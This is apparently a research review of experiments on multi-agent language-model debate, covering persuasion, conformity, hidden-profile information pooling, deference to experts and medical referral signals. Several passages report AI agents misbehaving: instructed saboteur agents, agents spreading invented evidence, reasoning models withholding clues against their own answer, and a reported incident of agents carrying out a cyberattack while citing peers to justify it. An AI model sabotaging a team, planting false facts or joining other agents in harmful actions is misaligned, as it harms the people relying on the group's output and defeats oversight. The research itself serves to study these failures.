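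The test was demanding for the reader, which had to respond with a single letter and could not write any reasoning first. The right answer was also always option A and the wrong one always option D. Every attempt at persuasion was for a wrong answer, so the experiment doesn't show whether padding would help a right answer as much. Even so, the result is a reason not to assume that a long justification is influential because it is good. If a justification requirement gets agents to write more, it could make their wrong answers more persuasive without making their right answers any easier to check.

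### The answer and the reasoning inside a message

*Who Convinced Whom?* instead shows an agent its peers' reasoning without their answers. The study used three models with roughly 8 to 10 billion parameters (Qwen3.5-9B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-4-E4B). Its 2,400 questions are divided equally among three categories: knowledge and reasoning, moral and political judgment, and safety, where the right response may be to refuse a harmful request. In each debate, three copies of one model answered and then had three rounds to revise. In a self-revision control, agents had the same number of rounds but did not see their peers' messages. Unlike Hao and colleagues' agents, these agents could see their own earlier reasoning as well as their earlier answer.

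The experimenters measured influence by the odds a reader gives to a disagreeing peer's answer over its own previous answer. They reported changes in the natural logarithm of those odds, in units called logits. An increase of one logit multiplies the odds by about 2.7.

On Qwen, messages with only the peers' answers shifted the odds toward the disagreeing peer by 0.59 logits, and messages with only their reasoning shifted them by 1.31. Complete messages shifted them by 1.95, about the sum of the two. If a reader favors its own answer over the peer's by four to one, the peer's answer starts with a 20% chance, ignoring other options. The answer alone would raise that chance to 31%, the reasoning alone to 48%, and the complete message to 64%, so only the complete message would make the reader switch.

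Reasoning made up 69% of the combined effect on Qwen and 60% on Gemma. The complete message had more influence than the sum of its two parts on Llama, and less on Gemma. But reasoning had the larger share on every model the study reports, including on moral and political questions.

The experimenters made the reasoning-only messages by deleting the line that stated the final answer, but the remaining working could easily give the answer away. The working was also much longer than the answer line. Some of the 1.31-logit effect may therefore come from the text's length or its conclusion rather than its reasons.

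*Herd Behavior* (Cho, Guntuku and Ungar, 2025), an independent study, supports the broad result. It found that GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, changed 30% of its answers to factual questions when its peers gave reasons, and 21–22% when it saw the same answers in four formats without reasons. When reasons were present, its changes were also less closely tied to how many peers agreed or disagreed with it. On opinion questions, reasons made little difference.

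### Whose text it is

The same response can influence a reader more or less depending on how it is labelled. *Who Convinced Whom?* swapped the text marked as the reader's own earlier response with a peer's response, without changing the wording of either. A separate test kept the argument the same but varied an invented description of the peer, who was either a tenured professor or an ordinary member of the public and had a strong, poor or unknown track record on similar questions.

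| Change to the prompt | Qwen | Llama | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| A text appears as the reader's own instead of a peer's | +0.75 | +1.09 | +1.30 |
| The reader's own text moves to another place in the prompt | −0.02 | +0.02 | −0.03 |
| The peer has a strong track record instead of a poor one | +0.56 | +0.88 | +1.91 |
| The peer is a professor instead of a member of the public | +0.08 | +0.01 | +0.79 |

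The figures are shifts, in logits, toward the answer that the text supports. On Qwen, marking a text as the model's own had more effect than a peer's bare answer did. Agents that can see their own earlier reasoning therefore tend to keep their answers partly because the reasoning is marked as theirs, whatever its quality. Hao and colleagues' agents could not see their earlier reasoning, which may be one reason so many of them switched.

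A peer's track record influenced all three models more than its status did. A professor with a poor record had less influence than a peer with no description. That ordering is sensible, and a designer who has real accuracy figures for each agent could use it. But the models gave weight to descriptions they could not check, so a false track record would presumably influence them as much as a true one.

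### Answers settled before the reader writes

If an agent considers a peer's argument by reasoning about it in writing, its new answer should emerge as it writes. *Who Convinced Whom?* tested this by taking responses in which an agent had changed its answer, cutting off the written reasoning at various points, and making the agent answer immediately. The earliest cutoff came after the agent had read that round's messages but before it had written anything. The table shows how often the agent's answer at that point already matched the answer it gave in the full response.

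| Model | Changes after reading peers | Changes in self-revision |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 65.4% | 22.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 52.4% | 35.4% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 48.5% | 12.6% |

About half to two-thirds of the changes agents made after reading peers' responses were already settled before they began writing, whereas agents revising alone usually changed their minds while writing. A bias in the method toward early decisions alone wouldn't explain this difference, because it would also make the figure high for agents revising alone.

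Two further tests on Qwen replaced the agent's own reasoning with other text before it answered. Neutral filler of the same length ("Let me work through this carefully," repeated) left the gap between debate and self-revision as wide as before. Reasoning about an unrelated question narrowed it from 43 points to 4.6. So the early decision could be disrupted, but extra text alone wasn't enough.

This is a problem for one version of the justification requirement, in which an agent must explain why it changed its answer, because many of the explanations would come after the decision. Research on faithfulness examines whether such explanations describe the real cause. The peer's reasoning may still have legitimately influenced the decision, since a model can process an argument as it reads. The test also left out questions with numerical answers, because the method needs a fixed set of options,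 so it excluded the arithmetic problems on which an agent would be most likely to check a peer's working line by line.

### What happened to the groups

The group results in *Who Convinced Whom?* also exclude numerical questions. They cover only questions that have a reference answer and that every agent answered readably at the start and at the end. If questions with unreadable answers were included, debate's gain would look like about three points, because unreadable answers were most common in the first round and counted against the opening vote.

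| Effect of three rounds of debate (percentage points) | Qwen | Llama | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, compared with a vote on the opening answers | +1.2 | +0.5 | +1.2 |
| Wrong unanimity, compared with self-revision | +3.1 | +7.4 | +3.6 |

The Llama gain in accuracy could be due to chance, and it combines a loss of four points on knowledge questions with a gain of four on safety questions. The vote counted only the three opening answers, whereas the debaters had written twelve responses by the end, although the study describes the two methods as matched in computation. The extra attempts might account for the whole one-point gain. The comparison with self-revision does allow for extra attempts, and there the accuracy gains on Qwen and Gemma were inconclusive. Debate did better than self-revision on Llama, mainly because Llama got worse when it revised alone.

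The rise in unanimous wrong answers is clearer and more troubling. After debate, the Qwen groups were wrong on 10.8% of questions and unanimously wrong on 9.8%, so a user who sent only the disputed answers to a human expert would miss about nine in ten of the groups' errors.

Most of this agreement came from the opening majority. Among groups that started with a two-to-one split and ended unanimous, 73–83% settled on the answer that already had two supporters. When the opening majority was wrong, debate ended in unanimous support for the same wrong answer 76% of the time with both Qwen and Llama. With self-revision, that happened 54% of the time with Qwen and 43% with Llama.

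Agents became even less independent in longer debates. The experimenters ran 600 of the questions for twelve rounds and calculated the effective number of voters from the correlation between the agents' errors. On questions that had divided the agents at the start, three debating agents ended up equivalent to 1.02 to 1.07 independent voters, depending on the model. Three self-revising agents were equivalent to 1.70 to 2.10. These figures rest on few questions (about 45 groups for Qwen), but the gap is wide on all three models. After only three rounds, there was also a gap across all questions with a reference answer, with debating groups equivalent to 1.07 voters and self-revising groups to between 1.27 and 1.62.

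### Why the vote hardly moves

Hao and colleagues' agents gave 192 more correct answers on the disputed questions after full reasoning than after self-revision, but the groups did not make more correct decisions. To see how this can happen, suppose five agents answer three questions, and the agents who get a question wrong all choose the same wrong answer.

| Question | Right after self-revision | Right after reading reasons | Group decision |
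|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 of 5 | 5 of 5 | Stays right |
| 2 | 2 of 5 | 3 of 5 | Becomes right |
| 3 | 3 of 5 | 2 of 5 | Becomes wrong |

The number of right individual answers rose from 8 to 10, but the group was right on two questions out of three both times. Reasons led two more agents to the right answer on the first question, but the group had already chosen it. On each of the other two questions, one agent's switch reversed the group's decision, making one decision right and the other wrong.

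Agents could become more accurate just by copying the majority. In Hao and colleagues' data, the opening vote was 1.1 points more accurate than the average agent across all questions. That entire difference comes from the disputed questions, where the vote was about five points more accurate. If every agent had adopted the opening majority's answer, individual accuracy on those questions would have risen by the same amount, and the vote wouldn't have changed. A rise in individual accuracy is therefore weak evidence that agents are learning from each other's reasons.

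Reasons improve the vote only if they correct wrong majorities more often than they overturn right ones. GPT-4o's reasons didn't help when only one agent had the right answer, and they increased the influence of wrong answers nearly as much as that of right ones.

One possible remedy is to make agents justify a change of answer. Hao and colleagues tested this with messages that contained only peers' answers. They told agents not to switch merely because others disagreed, but only if they could identify a concrete reason why their first answer was wrong and the alternative was better. In one test, they used the answer key to find agents that had started with the right answer, and gave the instruction to the 20% of these agents most likely to switch to a wrong one. Accuracy in that group rose from 42.5% to 57.1%.

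A system in real use has no answer key to show which agents are right. When Hao and colleagues instead gave the instruction to the 20% of agents most likely to switch answers, whether they were right or wrong, new errors fell by 1.4 percentage points, but corrections fell by 2.1. Accuracy was 0.8 points lower, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

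## Experiments in which agents hold different information or skill

Nearly all the agents in the experiments so far worked from the same facts, so they could learn from a peer's justification only what they might have worked out alone. Exchanging justifications should help much more when each agent knows something the others don't. If four agents vote without an exchange and only one holds a crucial fact, that fact can change at most one vote, and the other three never learn why the fourth disagreed.

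### Facts that nobody mentions

Suppose three people must choose between A and B. Seven facts favor A, four favor B, and all eleven carry equal weight. Everyone knows the four facts for B and one of the facts for A. Each person also knows two more facts for A that the others don't. Each therefore sees four facts for B and three for A, so all three vote for B. If they pooled their facts, they would see that A wins by seven to four. Psychologists call this kind of task a hidden profile because the right answer becomes clear only when members combine the facts that each of them alone knows.

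*Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making* (Stasser and Titus, 1985) tested whether people pool their facts. Groups of four students chose among three candidates for student body president. Candidate A had eight good points and the other two had four each. When every student read everything, 83% of the groups chose A, compared with 18% when each student read only two of A's good points and all of A's bad ones. The students knew that their classmates might have different information. All seven groups that chose A when the information was split had at least two members who already preferred A.

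Stasser and Titus gave two reasons why private facts go unmentioned. First, fewer people can bring them up. If each of four members has a 30% chance of mentioning any fact they know, a fact they all know has a 76% chance of coming up, compared with 30% for a fact only one of them knows. Second, people tend to recall and offer facts that support the option they already prefer, partly because of a "norm of advocacy", the expectation that members will argue for their own choice. A justification requirement could strengthen that norm, since each member would have to defend a position.

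Advocacy doesn't always suppress facts. In *Information sampling and group decision making*, Greitemeyer, Brodbeck and colleagues (2006) found that groups using an advocacy procedure discussed more shared and more unshared facts than groups in free discussion. With experience, these groups mentioned still more unshared facts, but their decisions did not significantly improve.

### The same failure in language models

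HiddenBench, a benchmark first posted in 2025, contains 65 hidden-profile tasks for language models. Li, Naito and Shirado (2026), in *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, describe one in which four agents choose where to evacuate people:

| Who knows it | Fact |
|---|---|
| All four agents | A bridge leads to West City, where hotels are ready with supplies. |
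| All four agents | A tunnel leads to East Town, which offers shelter and volunteers. |
| All four agents | A driveway and walking trails lead to North Hill. A mudslide blocks the trails, and the school there lacks privacy. |
| Agent 1 | The river is just below the bridge. |
| Agent 2 | A dam upstream will release water in a minute. |
| Agent 3 | A supply truck was heading to the tunnel. |
| Agent 4 | A massive fire blocks the supply truck. |

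North Hill is the right choice, although it looks like the worst. Water released from the dam will flood the bridge, the fire has cut off the tunnel, and the driveway to North Hill is still open. No agent can work this out alone, or even tell that its private fact matters. For example, an agent that knows the river is just below the bridge has no reason to avoid the bridge until another agent mentions the dam.

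Across 15 models, groups whose members each had only some of the facts answered 30.1% of the tasks correctly after discussion, while single agents with all the facts answered 80.7% correctly. The best groups, made up of copies of Google's 2025 model Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached 67.1%, which was 31 points below the same model working alone with all the facts. Models that did well alone did not reliably do well in groups.

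Li and colleagues also gave three of the tasks to people:

| | Split facts, before discussion | Split facts, after discussion | All facts, no discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 12.5% | 38.5% | 60.4% |
| GPT-4.1 (OpenAI, 2025) | 0.8% | 23.3% | 73.3% |

Discussion closed about half the gap for people and a third of it for GPT-4.1. Longer discussion didn't close the rest, as GPT-4.1's accuracy peaked with 15 rounds and fell to 13.3% with 20. On tasks for groups of different sizes, discussion raised GPT-4.1's accuracy by 35 percentage points with three agents and by less than one point with seven.

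GPT-4.1 wrote 57 of the 65 tasks, and Li and colleagues kept only tasks that GPT-4.1 agents usually solved when given all the facts and usually failed, before discussion, when the facts were split among them. This selection guarantees a wide gap between the two conditions before discussion, but it doesn't explain why so much of the gap remained afterward.

### Giving reasons and disclosing evidence

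An agent that prefers East Town can meet a justification requirement by citing the shelter and the volunteers, which are true and relevant facts that every other agent can check. But this justification omits the supply truck, the one fact the others needed to hear. A disclosure requirement would make the agent report the facts it holds, including those that count against its position or seem unimportant.

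Li and colleagues tested several instructions with GPT-4.1 on the same three tasks. When agents were told to reason step by step, accuracy was 22.2%, about the same as the 23.3% with the usual instructions. Telling them that members might hold different information raised accuracy to 36.7%, and telling them to share everything raised it to 46.7%. Step-by-step reasoning isn't quite a justification requirement, since the agents were already discussing the options in prose, but asking for more reasoning didn't help these groups, whose problem was missing facts.

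Even agents told to share everything left things out. In another test, on 18 tasks, the program itself attached all of an agent's information to its first message. Accuracy rose from 3.7% to 92.6% with GPT-4.1 and from 17.3% to 98.2% with Gemini 2.5 Flash. GPT-4.1 groups averaged 32% on all the benchmark's four-agent tasks, so the starting figures are suspiciously low and the gain is probably smaller than it looks. But the nearly perfect scores show that the models could combine the facts once they had them.

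A lighter rule did almost as well. Before voting, each agent had to share one or two relevant facts and give one reason why the leading option might be wrong, and had to do this twice. GPT-4.1 scored 80.0% on those tasks under this rule. Agents had to give both the facts and the reason, so the result doesn't show which of them helped.

Agents can easily share everything they know when the whole task contains only eleven facts. An agent that has spent a week reading server logs can't fit everything it read into a message, so it would have to judge which entries matter to other agents whose information it hasn't seen.

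In *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld*, Mansuri, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran nine models on hidden-profile tasks in August and September 2026. In each round, an agent could post a recommendation and at most one private clue. Newer reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, tended to share clues that supported their own answer and withhold clues that pointed to the right one. GPT-4o-mini, a weaker model from 2024, shared enough evidence more often but used it less well.

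A group's accuracy in these tasks is roughly the chance that it discloses enough evidence multiplied by the chance that it then answers correctly. In a hypothetical example, a group that discloses enough evidence 30% of the time and then answers correctly 90% of the time is right on 27% of tasks, while a group with 60% for both is right on 36%. For a similar reason, GPT-4o-mini gained more from discussion than the reasoning models did.

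Mansuri and colleagues also modeled what happens when agents hide their disagreement. Suppose that almost everyone holds the wrong answer. An agent with the right answer states the majority's answer instead with probability c, and when it does so it comes to adopt that answer with probability a. If it speaks up, open disagreement moves agents toward the right answer at a net rate γ. The correct minority grows only if (1 − c)γ is larger than ca, which means that c must be below

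γ / (γ + a)

With γ = 0.6 and a = 0.5, the minority can win as long as agents hide their disagreement less than 55% of the time. If a rises to 0.9, the limit falls to 40%. The reasoning models hid their disagreement less often than the other models did, but they adopted the majority's answer more readily, which lowered their limit. Switching off their reasoning made discussion more useful. Groups further above their limit gained less from discussion on three of the four benchmarks, as the model predicts, but MuSiQue showed no clear pattern.

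The model represents only whether answers are right, and it underestimated how often groups recovered from a wrong majority. The recoveries it failed to predict came when agents shared hidden clues in the discussion. Voicing disagreement and disclosing evidence are therefore separate ways to correct a group, and a rule that gets agents to do one may not get them to do the other.

### Facts that drop out along the way

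A fact that an agent has mentioned can still disappear from later messages. Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Deliberative Illusion*, followed individual facts through three rounds of discussion. They broke news stories and moral dilemmas from Reddit into short factual statements, and had GPT-5 mark as critical those whose omission could change how a reader judged the issue. Each agent then received some of the facts and an initial stance, yes or no. After every round, a language model checked which facts still appeared in any agent's response. The table shows the share of critical facts that had vanished by the end when all agents could read one another:

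| Model | News stories | Moral dilemmas |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 67.8% | 53.5% |
| Gemini 3 | 35.1% | 23.3% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 28.3% | 21.7% |

The loss of critical facts reached about 72%, the figure Wan and colleagues highlight, when GPT-4.1 agents passed their messages along a chain or through a tree. The other two models never lost more than 38%. Interaction caused most of GPT-4.1's loss on the news stories, because its agents lost only 19.2% of the critical facts when they wrote three rounds of responses without reading one another's.

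Some loss is harmless, since summaries are meant to leave things out, and human annotators agreed only moderately about which facts were critical. But GPT-5 judged that the facts remaining anywhere in the group gave a misleading picture of 34% of the news stories after one round and 58% after three. After discussion, groups also misjudged 19.2% of the moral cases that had a clear answer and that a single agent had judged correctly from the full story. Lost facts may not have caused these errors, because the information was also split among the agents from the start and they were assigned stances.

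Groups that combined GPT-4.1, Gemini 3 and Qwen 3.5 kept 59.8% of the critical facts in news stories, compared with 35.7% for groups of three GPT models. Most of this difference may come from replacing GPT models with models that drop fewer facts, rather than from diversity, because the three models in the mixed groups kept an average of 56% when each worked with its own copies.

### Asking for what is missing

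If agents don't know which of their facts matter, somebody can ask them. In *Consilience*, Babu, Kaur and colleagues (2026) add a controller that doesn't answer the question itself but decides what the group should do next. Before each round, the agents report how likely they think each option is. The controller combines these reports with measures of how much the last message repeated and how much new evidence it added. It then chooses one of four requests:

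| Request | Who receives it |
|---|---|
| Give a new fact and explain which options it supports or rules out | The agent that has spoken least |
| Contribute the facts that best separate the options | The agent that has spoken least |
| Explain your disagreement | The agent furthest from the group's view |
| Challenge the leading answer | The agent furthest from the group's view |

The most accurate version follows simple rules, such as asking for new evidence when the discussion becomes repetitive and challenging the group when it is confident but has heard little support for its answer. On HiddenBench, groups using this version averaged 83% across 12 models, ranging from very small models to DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a large 2026 model. Groups whose agents spoke in a fixed order averaged 26%. The groups using this version also scored 13 points higher than single agents that had all the facts, perhaps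 because facts are harder to overlook when they arrive one at a time.

The comparison with fixed turns is unfair because the controller uses more computation. To check its choice, it has an agent answer every available request, calculates how each answer would change the group's beliefs, and discards all but one of the answers. Babu and colleagues also offer a statistical guarantee, but it covers how close each request comes to the best one by the controller's own scoring, not whether the group's final answer is right.

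In tests that removed one request at a time, accuracy fell most without the requests asking quiet agents for facts, while removing the request to explain a disagreement made the least difference. This is the closest available comparison between asking for evidence and asking for reasons, but it is imperfect because an agent explaining its disagreement may also reveal a private fact.

Groups of people shared more facts with an AI facilitator but did not make better decisions. In *Bringing Everyone to the Table*, Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues (2026) had 281 groups of five choose a city for a sporting event. When a GPT-4o facilitator called on quiet members, groups discussed an average of 2.9 more facts, out of a possible 30. They chose the best city 23% of the time, compared with 31% for groups without a facilitator, a difference that could easily be chance. If the GPT-4o-assisted groups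 had decided by counting the pros and cons they mentioned, 63% would have chosen the best city.

Many of these groups had enough evidence in front of them and still picked the city that each member's briefing favored. An earlier study, *Information pooling* (Winquist and Larson, 1998), was more encouraging about disclosure. It found that the quality of a group's decision depended only on how much unshared information the group discussed.

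### Forecasts by the same and different models

Forecasting real events is a more natural test of pooling, because useful information about the future is scattered. *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds* (Schneider and Schramm, December 2025) had groups of three models forecast 202 questions from a tournament on the forecasting site Metaculus. Some groups combined GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and others used three copies of one of them. The members of a group either all received the same background information or each received a different third of it. The models made independent forecasts, read one another's forecasts and reasoning, and then forecast again.

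The table gives the log loss of each group's middle forecast. Log loss penalizes a forecaster for giving a low probability to what actually happened, so lower is better.

| Group | Information | Before | After | p-value of the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different models | Same for all | 0.501 | 0.481 | 0.017 |
| Different models | Split | 0.475 | 0.453 | 0.18 |
| Same model | Same for all | 0.525 | 0.545 | 0.14 |
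| Same model | Split | 0.517 | 0.525 | 0.72 |

Groups of different models improved by about 4%, and groups of copies got slightly worse. Only the result in the first row is statistically significant, and even that would narrowly miss the usual threshold after a correction for four tests. The practical gain is small, since a drop from 0.501 to 0.481 is like raising the typical probability given to the true outcome from 60.6% to 61.8%.

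The most likely explanation for the improvement is that different models gave each other different judgments. Pooling facts can't explain it. Schneider and Schramm found that first forecasts didn't differ significantly whether a model received none, a third or all of the background information, so the members had nothing useful to pool. For the same reason, the experiment provides little evidence about split information. A second attempt is also unlikely to explain the improvement, since copies of the same model had one too and didn't improve. Every model saw both the reasons and the numbers, so the gain may have come from the reasons or just from the numbers.

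### Teams that know who the expert is

Agents can also differ in skill, and a team could then do well by finding its best member and following that member's lead. In *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back*, Pappu, El and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models do this. They used copies of Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o-mini, two small models from 2024. In one task, four agents spent four rounds discussing how to rank 15 items by their usefulness after a crash on the Moon. Only one agent had an expert's explanation of what each item was good for.

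The team's ranking had 79% more error than the expert agent's. Telling the team who the expert was didn't help, as its ranking then had 82% more error than the expert's. In a similar task about survival at sea, the team had 56% more error than the expert when it wasn't told who the expert was, and 59% more when it was.

The transcripts suggest why. In one, the expert explained that a heating unit should stay low in the ranking because the spacesuits regulate temperature and the crew would be on the sunlit side of the Moon. Another agent acknowledged "valid points" and then proposed eighth place as a compromise. The expert's justification answered the question, but its teammate treated it as a position to bargain over. In the Moon task and in a third task, based on the student president experiment, teams did worse when members compromised more and better when they deferred to the expert. These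 are correlations, and the pattern was not significant in the task about survival at sea. Rankings also make compromise easy because agents can choose a rank between two proposals, which isn't possible when the answer is a single letter.

Telling agents who the experts are may help more when knowledge is divided among them. In a version of the student president task where each agent had extra information about one candidate, the team's excess error fell from 66% to 17% when all the agents knew who had information on which candidate. Both figures are uncertain by about 17 percentage points. An improvement is still plausible, because an agent can more easily ask for a missing fact if it knows who has it.

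Pappu and colleagues also tested teams of stronger models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, on 100 questions from each of five benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Best single model | Team, expert not named | Team, expert named | Always picking a correct member if there is one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (exam questions) | 86.5% | 86% | 86% | 91.8% |
| GPQA (graduate science) | 78% | 76% | 83% | 88.8% |
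| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 52% | 51% | 60% | 62.3% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (very hard questions) | 29% | 28% | 36% | 47.5% |
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 73.5% | 63% | 75% | 79% |

On Humanity's Last Exam, teams that weren't told who the expert was fell 41.1% short of the ideal in the last column, which no single model reaches. The paper's summary gives this as the largest loss "even when explicitly told who the expert is", but teams that were told fell 24% short on that benchmark. They also beat the best single model on four of the five benchmarks, so these stronger teams could make some use of expertise. But the researchers named whichever model did best on each question, and nobody has that information outside a benchmark. Without it, every team scored slightly or clearly below its best member.

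The tendency to compromise can help when a member is trying to do harm. Pappu and colleagues gave one agent the worst possible ranking in the two survival tasks and told it to sabotage the team. The teams' rankings hardly got worse, perhaps because the other members averaged the saboteur's views with their own, as they had with the expert's. No other agent had expert information, so the test doesn't show whether a team can listen to an expert and resist a saboteur at the same time.

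A saboteur that supplies false facts may be harder to resist than one that pushes a bad ranking. When Wan and colleagues gave one agent in each GPT-4.1 group invented evidence about a news story, the falsehood appeared in 58.9% of the groups' final outputs. GPT-4.1 had spotted all of these falsehoods when it could read the complete story. An agent with only part of the story often can't tell an invented fact from a real one that only its peer received, so a rule that makes agents disclose private evidence also needs a way to verify that evidence.

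## Experiments with conforming, mistaken or dishonest agents

A bad member can mislead a group by stating false facts, but an agent can also mislead it by being honestly wrong. Its peers may then conform, adopting its answer just because several others hold it. Requiring agents to write down their reasons might help them notice that they have no good reason to switch. But it also gives a mistaken or dishonest agent more text with which to persuade the others.

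### Asch's line test for language models

In the 1950s, the psychologist Solomon Asch showed people a line and asked which of three other lines was the same length. The answer was obvious, but a group of actors answered first and all chose the same wrong line. Participants went along with the actors about 32% of the time. When one actor gave the right answer, that fell to about 5.5%.

Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026), in *LLMs Trust Their Own*, adapted the experiment for 12 downloadable Llama, Gemma and Qwen models from 2024 and 2025, with 3 to 72 billion parameters. The nine sets of questions included a text version of the line test, school and college exam questions, and logic puzzles. Each model first answered alone, and the experimenters kept only the questions it got right. They then asked each of these again in a fresh prompt that listed the same wrong answer from seven scripted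 peers, given as a letter with no reasons.

Requiring models to explain their reasoning before answering halved conformity. They adopted the wrong answer 6.7% of the time, compared with 13.3% when they could reply only with a letter. Unlike the experiment by Hao and colleagues, which varied whether agents read reasons, this one varied whether an agent writes its own.

Some of that protection probably comes from solving the questions better, since reasoning made the models more accurate when they worked alone. Each model also tended to conform most on the tasks that other models also found hard. A model that guessed the right answer has little basis for keeping it when seven peers disagree. In 14 of the 108 combinations of model and task without reasoning, the models conformed more than Asch's participants did. Working alone, they typically solved about half the questions in those 14 combinations,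 compared with 69% in the others. One very small model, Llama-3.2-3B, conformed 40.8% of the time, while no other model exceeded 16.9%. Excluding it would lower the average from 13.3% to about 10.8%.

Soffer and colleagues also replaced some of the peers that gave the wrong answer with peers that gave the correct one. The table shows how often models still adopted the wrong answer. Small models have up to 4 billion parameters, medium ones 7 to 14 billion, and large ones at least 27 billion.

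| Correct peers out of seven | Small | Small, reasoning first | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 27.8% | 14.3% | 10.4% | 7.1% |
| 1 | 29.2% | 14.7% | 13.5% | 6.0% |
| 2 | 25.2% | 13.7% | 11.5% | 4.3% |
| 3 | 15.2% | 11.5% | 6.0% | 1.3% |
| 4 | 3.5% | 9.9% | 2.9% | 0.3% |

One correct peer helped the models much less than it helped Asch's participants. Small and medium models mostly gave up the wrong answer as its supporters lost their majority, much as GPT-4o did in Hao and colleagues' test. With reasoning, the small models changed more gradually. But an agent that is less influenced by its peers will also miss some of their corrections. In the last row, where four of the seven peers were right, small models that reasoned adopted the wrong answer more often than those that didn't. That group has only two models, so the figure is uncertain, but Soffer and colleagues cite a 2026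 study by Jiaming Qu and colleagues in which reasoning made models less likely to accept a consensus even when it was correct.

Reasoning also weakened the effect of irrelevant labels. Without reasoning, a model assigned to "Group Blue" followed a wrong majority from its own group 16.4% of the time and one from "Group Green" 4.2% of the time. With reasoning, the figures were 8.0% and 4.8%. Labels that describe peers as trustworthy may be more dangerous. Describing the mistaken peers as safety-certified raised conformity from 13.3% to 19.6%, although the model had no way to check the claim. The experimenters tested those labels only without reasoning, so it isn't known whether reasoning would have helped.

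An agent can also conform in its written reasoning. In 2026, OpenAI agents carried out a cyberattack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, one agent cited its peers' actions in its reasoning as a justification for continuing. That would have satisfied a rule that only required agents to give a reason, though anyone reading the reasoning could have spotted the problem.

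### Debates between strong and weak models

In Soffer and colleagues' study, the mistaken peers gave no reasons for their answers. In *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025) let mistaken agents explain themselves. They ran two-round debates among groups of three agents, drawn from GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, which are small models from 2023 and 2024. The models differed widely in ability, scoring 82.6%, 55.6% and 34.0% respectively on MMLU when they answered alone. The next table shows how debate changed the accuracy of the group's vote, in percentage points, for six of the ten groups.

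| Group | CommonsenseQA | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three GPT-4o-mini | −0.8 | +0.8 | +0.4 |
| Two GPT-4o-mini, one Mistral | −2.2 | −2.0 | −0.4 |
| One GPT-4o-mini, two Mistral | −3.0 | −7.0 | −2.4 |
| One GPT-4o-mini, two Llama | −1.8 | +3.0 | +4.4 |
| Three Llama | −4.4 | −3.8 | −3.4 |
| Two Llama, one Mistral | −8.0 | −8.2 | −6.8 |

Across ten groups and three benchmarks, debate lowered accuracy in 21 of 30 comparisons, including every one on CommonsenseQA. Wynn and colleagues stress that a weak member can harm a group even when stronger models outnumber it. The best evidence is that replacing one of three Llamas with Mistral roughly doubled the loss in accuracy. The losses for the group of two GPT-4o-minis and one Mistral are small enough to be due to chance. Strong members could also help, as one GPT-4o-mini did in mathematics when grouped with two Llamas.

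The group with two Mistrals is harder to interpret. Its vote before the debate was right on 90.2% of the GSM8K questions. A correct majority needs at least one Mistral to be right, and each Mistral alone got only 34.2%, so correct majorities could account for at most about 68%. The rest probably came from three-way ties, which the program settled in favor of GPT-4o-mini. A designer who didn't know which model was best couldn't count on that advantage, and some of the apparent harm from debate may just come from losing it.

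The individual answers are less ambiguous. More agents went from right to wrong than from wrong to right, and agents were most likely to abandon a right answer when no peer shared it. Some might have switched anyway, since there was no control in which agents revised their answers alone. Wynn and colleagues also told agents to maximize a payoff that they would receive only for correct answers. This didn't significantly reduce the harmful switches, and in many cases there were more of them, possibly because the agents couldn't tell bad arguments from good ones.

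### Agents that never change their minds

A stubborn agent can have more influence than its one vote would give it. In the earlier example of Choi and colleagues' urn model, three agents kept an average belief of 70% in the right answer. If one of them always gives the same wrong answer, the average belief of the other two falls to 65% after one round, 57% after three, and below 50% after seven. To prevent this, the other two need a way to recognize that the stubborn agent's repeated message contains nothing new, and a readable justification could provide one.

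Experiments suggest that real models often fail to recognize it. Soffer and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Isotta Magistrali and Chen Shani in which a committed minority could steer a population of models' collective decision over repeated rounds. Wynn and colleagues cite 2025 work by Mahak Agarwal and Divyam Khanna, who found that a model acting as judge often chose a confident, emotional falsehood over a calm, true answer. However, the stubborn saboteur in Pappu and colleagues' work barely affected its team.

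### Agreement as a signal for referral

Discussion can also make disagreement among agents less useful as a warning. This matters in medicine, where a system should refer doubtful answers to a clinician. In *Multi-agent LLM consultation increases agreement but weakens it as a deferral signal*, Nguyen, Kieu and colleagues (2026) tested how consultation among agents affects this warning.

The researchers tested Qwen3-32B, Llama-3.3-70B and Llama-3.1-8B, downloadable models from 2024 and 2025, on 1,272 questions from US medical licensing exams and 2,000 Vietnamese medical questions. Three copies of a model took different specialist roles, analyzed the question separately and voted. Another call to the model condensed their analyses into a report of three to five sentences. Each copy read the report and voted again, and a final call chose the answer.

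Here are the results for Qwen3-32B on the US questions, converted from percentages into questions per thousand:

| Votes | Before consultation | After consultation |
|---|---|---|
| Unanimous and right | 730 | 818 |
| Unanimous and wrong | 82 | 150 |
| Divided and right | 111 | 15 |
| Divided and wrong | 77 | 17 |

Suppose a hospital refers a question to a clinician whenever the agents' votes are divided. Using the first votes, it would refer 188 questions and catch 77 of the 159 errors. Using the second votes, it would refer only 32 and catch 17 of 167. The clinician would have less work, but mostly because the disagreements that signalled possible errors have disappeared. Accuracy hardly changes, so reporting only accuracy would not show this loss.

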